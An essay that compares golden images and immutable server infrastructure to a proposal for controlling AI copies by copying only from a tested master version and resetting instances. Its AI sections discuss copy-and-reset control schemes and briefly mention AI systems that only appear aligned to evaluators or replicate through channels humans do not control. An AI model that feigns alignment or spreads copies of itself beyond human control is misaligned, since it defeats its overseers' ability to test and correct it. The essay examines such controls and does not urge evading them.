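# Golden images and immutable infrastructure as precedents for controlling AI copies from a master version

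## What a golden image is, and why it bears on copies of an AI

A golden image is a complete, tested snapshot of a computer's disk from which an operator starts many identical servers. When the software needs a fix or an upgrade, operators who work this way build and test a new image, start new servers from it and shut down the old ones, rather than changing servers while they run. This practice has been called immutable infrastructure since 2013. It bears on artificial intelligence because a trained AI model is also a file that people can copy, and one proposal for controlling large numbers of AI copies would allow copying only from a protected master version.

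A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers over a network, such as requests to send a web page or check a password. In a large data centre, a server is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares one physical machine with several others, so an operator can create or delete one with a command. What a server does depends on the operating system, programs and settings files on its disk. A disk image is a single file that holds a copy of all of these as they were at one moment. If an operator starts a hundred virtual machines from the same image, they all start out identical.

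A container is a lighter package of the same kind. Its image holds one application and the files it needs, and the container uses the core of the host machine's operating system. Each running copy, whether a virtual machine or a container, is called an instance, and an operator's instances together make up its fleet. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* describes fleets of hundreds or thousands of instances. "Master copy" is a broader term than "golden image" and means the one authorized version from which an operator makes all running copies, whether of a server or of an AI model.

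Suppose a shop runs forty web servers and someone finds a security hole in a program they all use. In the approach Kief Morris of the software consultancy Thoughtworks described in *Immutable Server* (2013), engineers make the fix in the image, not on the running servers. They run automated tests on the changed image and create new servers from it only if it passes. Then they tear down every server that lacks the fix. The new servers differ from one another only in a few external settings, such as values the cloud platform passes to each one at startup, and Morris advises keeping such settings to a minimum.

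Operators of immutable infrastructure try to keep a server's installed software and configuration fixed, but other things on the server still change. It gets its network address after it starts, and its programs sometimes crash and need restarting. Mark Burgess, who founded the company behind the configuration tool CFEngine, called "immutable" a misnomer in InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, because a machine on which nothing ever changed would be useless.

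### How a server ages

Golden images and immutable infrastructure address configuration drift, in which running servers diverge from their intended configuration and from one another without any record of the changes. Chad Fowler (2013) described the problem in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, drawing on his own work as a developer and occasional system administrator.

A server can start to depart from its written description during an outage, when someone edits a settings file by hand. The service comes back, and the engineers go to bed, planning to record the change later in Chef, the tool that holds the description. Scheduled jobs that the company depends on turn up in odd places, and only one person knows about them. Someone installs application code outside the usual process. After a while, engineers can install new versions only by following certain manual steps. Administrators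 have patched the operating system many times, or they have never patched it and nobody now dares to. Chad Fowler calls the result "a house of cards". The engineers are afraid to change or replace the machine because they do not fully know how it works.

The hand edit may well have been the right decision in the middle of the night, but the only record of it is now on that server's disk. The server next to it has had different outages, so it has a different set of edits. An engineer who wants to know what the fleet contains has to inspect each machine, and a test that passes on one proves little about the rest.

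This is the experience of one practitioner, Chad Fowler, who took no measurements. His company, 6Wunderkinder, had been moving toward replaceable servers for only four months when he wrote, and he called the idea a work in progress. Other practitioners describe the same trouble. *Immutable Server* attributes it to the lack of any tool that manages a server's configuration completely, which leaves room for unexpected changes on any machine that runs for long. Fowler's remedy is to create each server by automation and never change it afterward, which rules out most of the problems on his list.

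### Where the terms come from

The practice of copying one prepared disk onto many machines is older than any of these terms. In the 1990s, administrators of offices and computer classrooms did it with disk-cloning programs such as Ghost, largely to avoid installing each PC by hand. The machines started out alike, but cloning did nothing to keep them that way. The terms that appeared in 2012 and 2013 all concern what operators do after the copy.

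According to O'Reilly's history, Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, described the "phoenix server" in 2012 as one that its operators can tear down and rebuild at will, and often do. They may still correct it between rebuilds. Morris's article of 13 June 2013 argued against making any changes to a running server, because each change brings some risk and a short-lived server gains little from corrections. He called such a machine an "immutable server" and credited the term to a colleague, Ben Butler-Cole, who had used it on an internal mailing list. Ten days later Chad Fowler published his post about ageing servers, and O'Reilly credits him with the term "immutable infrastructure".

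The word "immutable" came from programming. In languages such as Erlang and Haskell, a program does not change a piece of data once it exists; it makes a new piece with the new value. Many programmers believe that this makes software easier to reason about, based on what Chad Fowler calls informal evidence. Fowler proposed treating whole servers the same way. O'Reilly concedes that "immutable infrastructure" has no standard definition, and Mitchell Hashimoto, whose company HashiCorp makes tools for building images, told InfoQ that people sometimes say "phoenix servers" for the same thing.

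Replacing servers instead of repairing them caught on when it did largely because computing could be rented. A company that bought its own hardware had reason to look after each machine and take pride in how long it ran. Once operators could create and delete servers through software, replacement became easy, and O'Reilly argues that the practice can exist in full only in the cloud. Netflix, which *Immutable Server* names as the company furthest ahead, was driven largely by speed rather than consistency. Instances that start quickly from a finished image let a service grow with demand and recover from failures.

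### The proposal about AI copies

A trained AI model consists mainly of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a company can run many instances from one file. Instances can change as they work if they learn, keep memories or undergo further training. Golden images may be a precedent for a proposal that would let the operator of such instances copy only a protected master version. Changes to an instance would be lost when it shuts down, and would reach the whole population only if someone added them to the master.

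In the proposal, the master resembles an animal's germline, the line of cells that leads to eggs and sperm, and the running instances resemble the soma, the rest of the body's cells. A mutation in a skin cell can pass to that cell's descendants within the same body, but not to the animal's offspring. Biologists call this separation the Weismann barrier. The essay *We Die Because it's a Computational Necessity* describes it as a strict division between an immortal germline and a mortal body. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, are more guarded and write that body cells are "largely excluded" from future generations.

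The restriction matters because evolution by natural selection needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. If some AI copies were better than others at getting themselves copied, and their copies kept the trait, the trait would spread whether or not anyone wanted it. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an exact copy of a weight file carries no variation. A model that reproduces only by exact copying therefore cannot evolve. But this holds only while every copy comes from the same unchanged file. If operators let instances change and then copy the changed instances, the new copies inherit their differences.

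Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that biological diseases evolve because cells and viruses make occasional errors in copying DNA or RNA, whereas digital error correction can reduce the rate of such errors to practically zero. Copies of a program would then vary only because they receive different inputs. But software has no natural equivalent of the separation between an animal's reproductive cells and the rest of its body, so a person who copies a running program along with its stored data copies everything it has accumulated. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, similarly says in its summary of a 2026 paper on evolvable AI that such systems could inherit acquired traits, which biological organisms generally cannot. People would therefore have to set and maintain a rule to stop an AI population from passing on acquired changes.

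### What the sources of the proposal say

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes most of the elements of this approach. It concerns whole brain emulations, which are software models of particular human brains detailed enough to do a person's work. An owner could save an emulation's state when it was rested and productive, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. The same method could keep a workforce loyal. Testers would put copies of one saved state through staged situations until they understood its motives. A fresh copy of that state would then replace each worker after a short period of work, before the worker's values had time to drift.

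That is close to a golden image, but Shulman also allows copies to be made from altered copies. For longer jobs, he has the owner take new snapshots after a copy has learned what the job requires, and make further copies from those. He also imagines training thousands or millions of copies in different ways and using the best performers to build the template for the next generation. The next generation then inherits the acquired changes that the owner selects. The equivalent on a server fleet would be to save the best-performing running machine, including any hand edits, as the new golden image. The paper does not simply recommend this approach. Shulman expects competition to favour groups of emulations that accept deletion in this way, and he warns that the same technique could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

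In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson restated the idea in a form closer to the strict rule, with a single central emulation that permits only brief copies of itself. He objected that copies working at different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations back into one mind. The emulation that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than a specialist would be. His objection applies most to work that takes long experience to do well, and much less to short tasks that a fresh copy can do.

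Finnveden and colleagues discuss resetting while asking whether institutions run by AI could hold to fixed goals for millions of years. They are unsure whether AI systems would drift as they learned, so they list precautions. One is to reset systems often to a well-tested state wherever the task does not need long context. Another is to start a completely reset system for a high-stakes decision and tell it only what it needs to know. The general principle is to give less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to relatively unchanged ones. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is wise. They note that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also have interests that count morally.

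Neither text compares its scheme to servers, golden images or the germline. Shulman mentions multicellular life and social insects once, as other cases in which evolution rewarded cooperation. The abstract of his January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to intelligent programs in general and again compares them to social insects. The strict master-only rule therefore goes further than either text.

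More recent work on AI evolution comes closer to the rule. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to HUN-REN's summary, they want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralized and complete. Maarten Boudry is less alarmed in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), but he also argues that whether evolving AI becomes dangerous depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Centralized control is still a looser requirement than copying only from a single master, since a breeder may choose to breed from an animal's improved descendants.

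*Code Is the Body* (2026) describes an engineering design for software agents with a built-in, germline-like barrier. An agent's "body" of code, tools and tests can pass to its descendants, but its private state cannot. Humans decide which changes to the body to adopt. However, parent and descendant then keep separate version histories, so the design leads to many master versions.

Writers on servers have also used analogies from biology, though not from heredity. O'Reilly compares replacing instances to the way a human body constantly replaces its cells. Burgess, who prefers correcting servers in place, told InfoQ that a body can safely lose skin cells because it has plenty more, whereas there is no such surplus inside a cell, and DNA needs continual repair. His comparison suggests that an operator can be careless with instances but not with the master, since damage to the master reaches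 every later copy.

### What the precedent can inform

A server does not try to get itself copied, so the history of servers is a poor guide to an AI that does. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that humans currently decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate, and considers systems that merely appear aligned to their evaluators or replicate through channels humans do not control. Golden images provide no experience with either kind of system, but they do provide more than a decade of experience with people who have to keep such a rule under deadlines and during outages, whereas Shulman, like Finnveden and colleagues, was reasoning about machines that nobody had yet built.

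The part of that experience most relevant to the germline comparison is the handling of persistent state. Some data, such as customer records and logs, has to outlive the server that wrote it, and *Immutable Server* suggests moving it to separate storage that a new instance can use. Chad Fowler told InfoQ that relational databases were among his "cheats", which his company increasingly left to an outside service. Finnveden and colleagues face the same difficulty, granting that an AI cannot act competently in the world if it is constantly reset. If an AI's memories are kept in a store that survives each reset, and every new instance reads them, acquired changes pass from one instance to the next even though nobody has copied an instance.

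Following the rule can be slower than breaking it. Chad Fowler acknowledged to InfoQ that fixing a live server by hand took less time than replacing it, so he planned to mark any server fixed this way for automatic replacement. At the time, his team was still doing this manually. The same problem would arise with AI if an instance learned something valuable a week before a deadline and copying it would be much quicker than changing and retesting the master.

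Immutable infrastructure also requires upkeep. Hashimoto warned in the InfoQ panel that a fleet can diverge more under this practice than under constant correction if operators release new images without retiring the servers that run old ones. He thought organizations sometimes find it difficult to enforce the discipline needed to avoid this. Burgess added that one image rarely suits everyone, so somebody has to make and manage enough different ones. Hanson's point about specialists implies a similar burden for AI, since an operator who wants several kinds of worker has to test and update a separate master for each.

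## The case for replacing servers and never changing them

The main argument for replacing servers is that it makes testing more reliable. A change that works on one long-running server may fail on another because their contents have drifted apart. When every server starts from one tested image, they all begin with the files that passed the test.

In the InfoQ panel, Hashimoto compared a finished image to a compiled program and the configuration scripts behind it to source code. A script that works today may fail in a few months because a library it depends on has changed. With an image, the software is installed before any server starts, so much less can go wrong at launch.

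Replacing servers also makes failed changes easier to deal with. For a long time, Salesforce, a business software company, updated a fixed set of servers in place. Appajodu and Bahramshahry write in *How Salesforce uses Immutable Infrastructure in Hyperforce* that a failed upgrade could leave a server with only some of its changes, which made recovery very complicated. If a replacement server fails to start, the old one is still there, unchanged.

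### From recipe to finished image

A build system makes an image from a recipe, which consists of written instructions and inputs. Tkachenko's *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* describes the recipe used at the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix. Its main part was a file that listed an application's code, the other software it needed and its startup scripts. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, told the US standards agency NIST that it keeps application code, settings and operating-system changes in version-controlled repositories. A member of the responsible team must approve each change, and the pipeline blocks any change that lacks approval. No engineer has to approve the change again before it reaches customers. These pipelines handle more than machine images, but their safeguards suit images equally well.

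A build machine then follows the recipe. Stitch Fix used a Netflix tool that attached a copy of a clean disk to the build machine, installed the application on that copy and saved the result as a new image. AWS runs its builds without network access, partly to make the same inputs more likely to produce the same result.

The next step is testing. At the messaging company Slack, the build service starts temporary servers from each new base image and checks them before publishing the image, according to Slack's *Shipyard*. AWS deploys changes to several trial environments, where tests use the service as a customer would and check that it rejects invalid requests properly. The last environment copies the real one as closely as possible, including its alarms.

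AWS's build system also signs the packaged software, which lets later stages check where it came from. The finished image goes into a registry, from which servers can fetch it. Operators can identify the image by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. In practice, no two different images have the same hash. At Slack, a new base image automatically triggers the pipelines that build each team's images on top of it. HashiCorp's *Create immutable infrastructure* adds that the version history and build logs give auditors a record of what changed, when, and who approved it. HashiCorp sells tools for this work, but the method itself provides this benefit.

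At Stitch Fix, packaging the code took 3 to 4 minutes, building the image 7 to 12, and deploying it 5 to 10, so even a one-line correction took 15 to 26 minutes. Tkachenko admits that repeating the process because of a small error was sometimes frustrating. To avoid this, her team first tested the installation in a container that closely resembled the servers and started in about a second.

### Rollout and rollback

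To release a new version, Stitch Fix started a full group of new servers alongside the old ones. Its load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, kept sending them to the old group until the new servers passed a health check, a test request that a working server answers normally. The team then switched traffic to the new group and could destroy the old one. Some Salesforce teams first send a small percentage of customer traffic to the new version and check for problems before sending the rest. Running two groups at once requires spare capacity, and Appajodu and Bahramshahry warn that providing it takes planning when many services do this at the same time.

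Large operators usually release an image in stages, because a fault in the master reaches every server started from it. Slack's deployment system updates one part of the fleet, monitors key measurements and automatically restores the previous version if they get worse. Amazon divides each region of its cloud into separate Availability Zones, and AWS's *Implement change* says one of the company's most important rules is that its own deployments should not touch several zones in a region at once.

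Operators also roll back by replacing servers. They start servers from the previous image and destroy the ones made from the new image, without having to work out how to undo each change. Hashimoto said this had saved his company from serious problems a few times, and he recommended it for returning to a recent version after small changes. Rollback does not restore data that the new servers have already altered.

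Old and new servers also have to work together while both are running. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of two servers that signal to each other every five seconds to show they are running. If one receives no signal in that time, it treats the other as failed and closes the connection. If a new version signals only every ten seconds, the new servers work well with each other, but old servers keep closing their connections to new ones during a rollout or rollback.

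AWS makes the change in two deployments. The first sets every server to wait ten seconds, though all of them still signal every five. The second changes how often they signal. Engineers can safely reverse either step, but not both together, so they usually wait a few days between them to be sure they won't need the original version again. They also check that every server has received the first deployment, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy.

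Testing can also miss this kind of fault. In one AWS test environment, each service had only one server, and in another, the engineers updated all the servers at once to save time. Old and new versions never ran side by side in either environment, so the tests passed and the faults appeared in production. AWS now updates about half of a test fleet, then the rest, and then rolls everything back in the same way. Replacing whole images determines what is on each server, but engineers still need to test how different versions interact.

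### Traugott and Brown's argument

Eleven years before Chad Fowler wrote about immutable infrastructure, Traugott and Brown (2002) tried to explain in *Why Order Matters* why servers become unpredictable when operators change them in place. Both were system administrators. Traugott had built a tool called ISconf in 1994 to get control of 300 machines, and he later found other tools harder to use because they did not make changes in a fixed order.

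They divide ways of managing servers into three classes:

- **Divergence:** configuration drift goes unchecked. To detect it, ask how engineers make a change on running servers, how they add it to the build for new servers, and how it reaches servers that were down that day. Different answers suggest a diverging fleet.
- **Convergence:** a tool repeatedly corrects running servers toward a stated policy that covers only part of their contents, often a few hundred files or fewer.
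- **Congruence:** the whole disk, apart from user data, matches a full description of what it should hold. To detect it, ask how the operator would rebuild the oldest and most complex server after losing it. In a congruent fleet, software can repeat years of administrators' work in an hour with nobody present.

Traugott and Brown consider convergence far better than divergence, and they concede that it is better than pure congruence at repairing servers automatically. They object that nobody can tell when convergence has finished. Some files always remain outside the policy, and a difference in one of them may be harmless today but cause a later change to fail. They knew of no diverged fleet that had become congruent through convergence alone.

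#### Circular dependencies and order

A configuration tool runs on the server it changes, and it depends on the same operating system, shared libraries and settings files that it alters. One change can therefore affect how the tool makes the next, even if nobody has touched the tool. Traugott and Brown compare such a server to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that can rewrite its own program.

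Their example is an administrator who uses the configuration tool CFEngine to upgrade CFEngine itself from version 1 to version 2. Each server must install version 2 before it uses settings written for that version, because version 1 cannot run them. The server must also update the scheduled jobs that start CFEngine, since the program's name has changed. If it updates them too early, CFEngine may stop running, and the administrator can no longer use it to repair the damage.

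The order of changes can matter even when they look unrelated. Traugott and Brown cite *An Analysis of RPM Validation Drift* (Hart and D'Amelia, 2002), a study of software packages for Red Hat Linux, an operating system common on servers. The study describes five packages for the Apache web server that each install a different version of one file, *mod_autoindex.so*. The server keeps the version from whichever package the administrator installs last. Two servers can therefore have the same five packages, all from the right source, and still differ.

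The case shows that the files differed, not that they behaved differently. Hart and D'Amelia suspected that all five versions worked alike, but they had no easy way to check. They found no conflicts of this kind within the standard Red Hat 7.2 distribution. The risk came mainly from adding outside packages to a system that its supplier had tested without them.

Traugott and Brown propose recording the order in which changes passed testing and repeating it on every production server. Testing every possible order is impractical even for ten changes, which can be applied in 3,628,800 different orders. At one hour per test, that would take about 414 years.

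That figure assumes that any order is possible and that each one needs its own test. In practice, many orders lead to the same result. For instance, administrators could install the five Apache packages in 120 orders but would get only five versions of the disputed file. Traugott and Brown accept that some changes are independent, but establishing this takes inspection and testing that can never be complete, and mistakes are costly. They conclude that it is cheaper to keep the one order already known to work.

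The same reasoning applies to undoing a change. Uninstalling a package may not restore the server, because installing it may have overwritten existing files. Traugott and Brown think the only safe method is to put back the disk's earlier contents, which an operator does by returning to the previous image.

#### Treating a difference as a breach

If a server in a congruent fleet does not match its description, then a program, a procedure or the system's security has failed. The operator may not know which, or how much of the disk is affected. Traugott and Brown recommend treating all three cases as a security breach, which means correcting the cause and then rebuilding the server. Fixing only the visible difference could leave others that nobody has noticed.

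This rule makes sense only where differences are rare. On a converging fleet, unexplained differences are normal, and an operator who treated each one as a break-in would spend nearly all their time investigating them. On a congruent fleet, there should be no differences, so finding one is informative. Appajodu and Bahramshahry describe a related benefit at Salesforce, where each new deployment erases any foothold an attacker has gained on the old servers. The attacker can still return through the same weakness if it is also in the new image, so operators have to fix it before they redeploy.

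#### Replaying changes and copying disks

Traugott and Brown reached congruence mainly by applying recorded changes in order, rather than by copying images. ISconf kept a journal of every change for each type of server, starting with the first installation. A new server began from a basic image and replayed the journal, while existing servers received each new entry as it arrived. Once the accumulated changes took about forty minutes to replay, the administrators made a fresh image from an up-to-date server and started later builds from that.

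Users of golden images copy the finished disk to each server instead of replaying the changes there. Traugott and Brown recognized that this avoids the circular dependency, because a machine usually receives its new disk image while running from somewhere else, such as memory or the network. They did not consider cloning enough, because administrators went on to change the clones. Immutable infrastructure forbids those changes. The build system must still get the order right when it makes the image, but only once per image rather than once per server.

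The proposal about AI copies would rely on copying in the same way. An AI instance that learns as it works resembles the self-modifying servers in Traugott and Brown's argument, because what it has learned can affect what it takes from the next experience. If two instances received the same lessons in different orders, their operator could not assume that a safety test of one applied to the other. Starting both from one tested master would remove that problem only until they began to learn. This is only an analogy, since Traugott and Brown were writing about disks and software packages.

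#### Theory and experience

Traugott and Brown say that they have not proved their theory. They call the Turing machine comparison a thought experiment, present its steps as hypotheses and invite others to refute them. They describe it as "still an open question" whether order must matter on every server of this kind.

Their practical claims rest on separate evidence. They report that they built and maintained many thousands of machines by applying changes in order, with high reliability and low costs, and that strangers were still running some of the first systems years later. They got worse results when they tried to do without ordering. They also estimate that most organizations would recover the cost of moving from divergence to congruence in less than eight months. That estimate comes from a model of a growing fleet that starts with 300 servers, although they say it agrees with the real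 conversions they carried out.

This is substantial experience, but the people reporting it also wrote the tool, and they made no controlled comparison. Their clients gained automation and a proper test environment along with a fixed order, so it is hard to isolate the benefit of ordering. Their evidence is strongest against unrecorded manual changes. It is less useful for judging whether images are better than a well-run convergent system. Burgess, who attended the early discussions, still preferred repairing servers to replacing them.

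### How missed changes add up

Small failures accumulate on servers that an operator changes in place. Suppose that 1,000 servers each receive 100 changes over several years, and that each server has a 0.5% chance of missing any given change, because it is down at the time or because an installation fails without anyone noticing. The chance that a server receives all 100 changes is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 60.6%, so about 394 servers will have missed at least one. Roughly 304 will lack exactly one change and 90 will lack two or more, in many different combinations that nobody has tested.

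Now suppose the operator makes each of the 100 changes by building a new image and replacing every server, and each replacement also fails 0.5% of the time. After any one rollout, about 5 servers are still on the wrong version. The 100 rollouts produce about 500 failures, the same total as before, but the failures do not accumulate, because the next successful replacement brings a server fully up to date whatever it missed earlier. Those 5 servers are also easy to find if the operator records the hash of the image each server started from, because their hashes don't match the new image's. Most of them are running an older image that once passed its tests.

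The 0.5% is an illustration, not a measured rate, and the result depends on several assumptions, including that misses are independent. But a server that is often unreachable will probably miss many changes, so the 500 misses would fall on fewer machines. In the extreme case, 5 servers would miss all 100 changes and the other 995 would miss none.

The calculation also assumes that nothing retries a missed change. That is true of manual edits and of scripts that send out a change once, which Traugott and Brown list among the causes of divergence. A convergent tool checks repeatedly and would repair most misses in the files it manages, so the figure of 394 does not apply to a fleet that uses one. Finally, the recorded hash shows only which image a server started from, so it will still look correct if someone has edited the server since then.

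### How Slack adopted replacement

Slack ran tens of thousands of rented virtual machines and for years corrected them in place with Chef. Scheduled runs checked each server and reversed unexpected changes. Before giving up this approach, Slack's engineers added versioned configuration and separate production environments that limited the damage from a bad update. They still found drift inevitable and had difficulty deploying changes to one service at a time. Containers solved these problems for some services, but others could not easily move to them.

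The replacement system, Shipyard, starts from a shared base image called "slack-zero", which contains the operating system and the security and monitoring software. Each team then adds its service to that image to make its own. Slack still uses Chef, but mostly while building an image and briefly when a server first starts. Because the slow work is done before a server starts, new servers are ready in seconds rather than minutes.

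One drawback of the change is that it ended the scheduled runs that used to reverse unexpected edits. Slack relies instead on a program called the Reaper, which replaces servers that have passed a maximum age or that other systems have flagged as possibly altered. Logging in to a production server by hand is enough to flag it. This is close to Traugott and Brown's rule, although Slack acts on the possibility of a change. It plans to make the Reaper more selective so that harmless logins do not lead to replacements. Teams can limit how many of their servers the Reaper replaces at once, and anyone handling an emergency can pause it across the fleet.

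Slack's engineers say Shipyard works really well for short-lived services, but they give no figures for outages or faults before and after the move. They describe their servers as "semi-immutable" because passwords and other secrets can change while a server runs. They had not yet worked out how to handle machines they could not replace quickly, including those that store Slack's data.

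## The case for correcting servers where they stand

Some servers, such as the ones that store Slack's data, are hard to replace, so their operators have to change them while they run. Mark Burgess, who started writing CFEngine, a tool for correcting running servers, in 1993, prefers this method for servers in general. In a December 2006 magazine column in his series *Configuration Management*, he mocked the idea of "golden master" servers worshipped by hundreds or thousands of clones. He saw this as factory thinking from the days when customers could have a car in any colour as long as it was black.

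Burgess took his argument from Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*. Toffler expected automation to increase variety, because better technology makes it cheaper to vary a product. Burgess thought the same was true of computers, and asked what information technology was for if it could not manage many tailored designs. In a second column in February 2007, he wrote that the largest CFEngine sites ran tens of thousands of machines, in some cases ranging from laptops to supercomputers. He gave no figures for how reliably they worked.

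Burgess also thought that administrators paid too much attention to configuration. An organization cares about the files on its computers' disks only because they affect how the computers behave. Administrators generally assume that a correctly configured computer will behave correctly, but Burgess called this a hypothesis that, as far as he knew, nobody had convincingly proven.

### How a correcting tool works

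With a correcting tool, the operator writes a policy describing the state a server should end up in, and the tool determines what to change. Burgess (2011), in *Testable System Administration*, compares this to satellite navigation, where the driver enters a destination and the device finds another route if a road is closed. At regular intervals, the tool checks the server against each item in the policy and corrects whatever differs. It does not need information about how the server got into its present condition.

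Suppose a web server has to run programs written in PHP, and one of the server's add-on modules has a security hole. The operator writes a rule that the list of modules must include PHP and must not include the faulty module. CFEngine edits that list and leaves the rest of the settings file alone, so the operator doesn't need to know what else is in the file or who manages it. Burgess compares wiping and reinstalling a faulty machine to tearing down a building to change a lightbulb. He grants that people have a reason to reinstall, because finding out by hand what has changed takes a long time.

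The idea comes from Claude Shannon's theory of how to send messages over a noisy line. Burgess treats the correct configuration as a message, such as ABCD, which users and ordinary operation may garble into ABXD. The tool restores it by repeating the original. In his notation, a correcting operation *C* has the effect

*C*(any state) → policy state.

Applying *C* to a server that already complies leaves it as it is.

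A step that changes nothing further when repeated is idempotent. Only the second of these two instructions has that property:

- Add PHP to the list of modules.
- If PHP is not on the list of modules, add it.

If a tool follows the first instruction every half hour, it adds another copy of PHP to the list each time. With the second, it changes the list only once. A correcting tool runs the same instructions indefinitely, so it can safely use only the second kind.

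The result also depends on what the tool checks. Burgess gives two versions of an instruction to install a package, both inspired by real examples. One installs the package if its "read me" file is missing. The other checks for a working copy of the program. If someone deletes the program but leaves the "read me" file, the first version does nothing. Burgess complained that many tools sacrificed this kind of precision for readability. He hoped that Puppet, a newer correcting tool with a more readable language, would avoid the problem.

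### What "on average" concedes

In *On the theory of system administration* (2003), Burgess proved a limited link between configuration and behaviour. If operators write policy only in a suitable language, they can choose configuration changes that lead to predictable behaviour on average. He concluded from this that no method of managing configuration can guarantee that a computer is always correctly configured, unless nobody uses the computer.

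In an earlier version under the same title, Burgess (2000) shows where the average comes from. He writes a computer's actual state as *S* + *δS*, where *S* is the ideal state that the policy defines and *δS* is a random disturbance caused by the computer's users. Averaging over time removes the disturbance, but only if the policy changes much more slowly than the users' behaviour, over weeks or months rather than hours or days.

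A low average error rate can hide serious errors. Suppose a tool checks and corrects every server every 30 minutes, and someone makes a wrong edit on each server once every ten days, at a random moment. Each error lasts 15 minutes on average, so each server is wrong about 0.1% of the time. In a fleet of 1,000 servers, about one is wrong at any moment. For most settings that hardly matters. But if the error lets an intruder in, the tool will correct the setting within half an hour without undoing what the intruder did in the meantime.

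Burgess's conclusion applies to every method, including golden images. A server started from a tested image also begins to change once people use it, and replacing it every week is a slower form of correction. The methods differ in how much they correct. According to the 2000 paper, an incomplete policy determines only part of a computer's state. If someone edits a file that no rule covers, the error persists because the tool never restores that file. A fresh image replaces the file along with everything else.

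### The dispute with Steve Traugott

Traugott raised this problem at a workshop on CFEngine in 2001, where he told Burgess he was wrong. Traugott had followed Burgess's work since 1994 and had once expected to use CFEngine for his next project. He found it surprisingly hard to persuade the audience, which regarded a fixed order of changes as something to avoid. He and Lance Brown discussed it over dinner later that week, which led to the paper on why order matters.

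Their objection is that some files always remain outside the policy and nobody can tell when convergence is complete. Traugott and Brown give the example of a settings file from which someone has removed the comments. The leftover difference seems harmless because the server runs exactly as before, but two years later an engineer may misunderstand the file when designing a change. Operators of a fleet with such differences therefore have to test each change on every production server, which means either taking the server out of service or exposing its users to untested code.

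Burgess accepted that Traugott's alternative, wiping a machine and repeating a known series of steps, was reasonable for anyone who thought in terms of production lines. But he objected that when each step depends on the one before, a single failure stops all the rest, and that such a series is hard to adapt to many different machines. He also objected that a computer is never isolated from its surroundings. It shares databases and network routing tables with other machines, so outside influences get back in even if its disk was clean at the start.

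He also admitted a weakness in his method. Ideally, corrections are independent and can be made in any order, but creating and deleting files can make the order matter. In *Testable System Administration*, he added that software packages tie many settings together, and that no existing operating system can be managed completely by independent corrections. In his 2011 conference slides, *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, he conceded that complex sets of instructions depend on order, though he thought the ordering was sometimes artificial.

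#### Which points survive

Traugott's point about unmanaged files has held up best, and Burgess's own theory supports it. *Configuration Synchronization*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, gives a practical reason operators do not extend the policy to every file: someone has to write, test and maintain the instructions for each item. A tool can correct drift only in items that somebody has described, although Puppet's makers advertised that it would "eliminate configuration drift".

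The claim that nobody can tell when convergence is complete applies only to fleets that had already drifted before anyone began correcting them. Traugott and Brown say that if operators first load a known configuration on every server, then make only changes that cannot affect one another, the result counts as congruence. They regretted that most CFEngine users did not work this way. The main difficulty with this method is knowing that two changes cannot affect each other.

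Burgess's criticism that replacement adapts poorly is much weaker than it was. In 2002, Traugott and Brown needed between ten minutes and two hours to rebuild a machine. Each of Slack's teams now has its own image, and a new server is ready in seconds. The criticism still applies to laptops and to servers that hold large amounts of data, and operators with many variants must maintain many images. Burgess noted in 2011 that the data centres of Google and Facebook were often simpler than those of banks and armies, which grow by acquiring other organizations' systems.

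His point about shared databases still fully holds, because a new server that connects to a corrupted database reads the same corrupted data as the server it replaced. Traugott and Brown's scheme does not address this problem because it excludes user data.

Burgess was right that matching disks do not show that a server behaves well, since every copy of a faulty image has the same fault. But Traugott and Brown defined congruence by the contents of the disk because those can be described completely, and they held that behaviour cannot be. An operator can therefore verify that two disks match but has no equally complete check on how the servers behave.

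To correct an AI copy in place, an operator needs a description of the desired state that software can check. For a server this may be one line in a settings file, but a habit that an AI has learned is not stored in a line that a tool could find and restore. It is much easier to check that a copy's weights still match the master's. A match would show that the copy had not changed, but not that the master was safe to copy.

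### Tests of real correction scripts

Burgess's method assumes that the instructions are safe to repeat. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption on scripts for Chef, the tool Slack used. Operators share these scripts in bundles called cookbooks. The researchers chose 161 public cookbooks, favouring popular ones and deliberately including many with custom commands. They tested several versions of some, which brought the total to 298.

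Each test ran a cookbook's tasks in a fresh container, sometimes stopping partway, then started again from the beginning. A task failed if it produced an error after succeeding once, or if repeating it made a conflicting change. In 3,671 tests, the researchers found 263 faulty tasks out of 4,112, or about 6%. One faulty task is enough to spoil a cookbook, and 92 of the 298 cookbooks, almost a third, had at least one.

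That proportion probably overstates how common the problem was. The researchers deliberately included custom commands, which are especially prone to such faults. They also counted some cookbooks several times, and their list of versions suggests that six cookbooks account for 31 of the 92. Of the 20 most popular cookbooks, 11 had no faulty tasks in any version tested, and the developers of four others had removed the faults by the latest version.

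One fault was in a cookbook for Tomcat, a program that runs web applications. An early task writes a settings file from the account "tomcat", and a later task rewrites it from the administrator's account, which then owns the file. If the run stops right after the rewrite or right after the next task, the following run fails because "tomcat" no longer has permission to write to the file. If the run gets one task further, it creates another file that makes the next run skip the early task, which avoids the failure. Only 2 of the 23 tests of this cookbook failed, and an operator who ran the whole cookbook twice would have seen nothing wrong.

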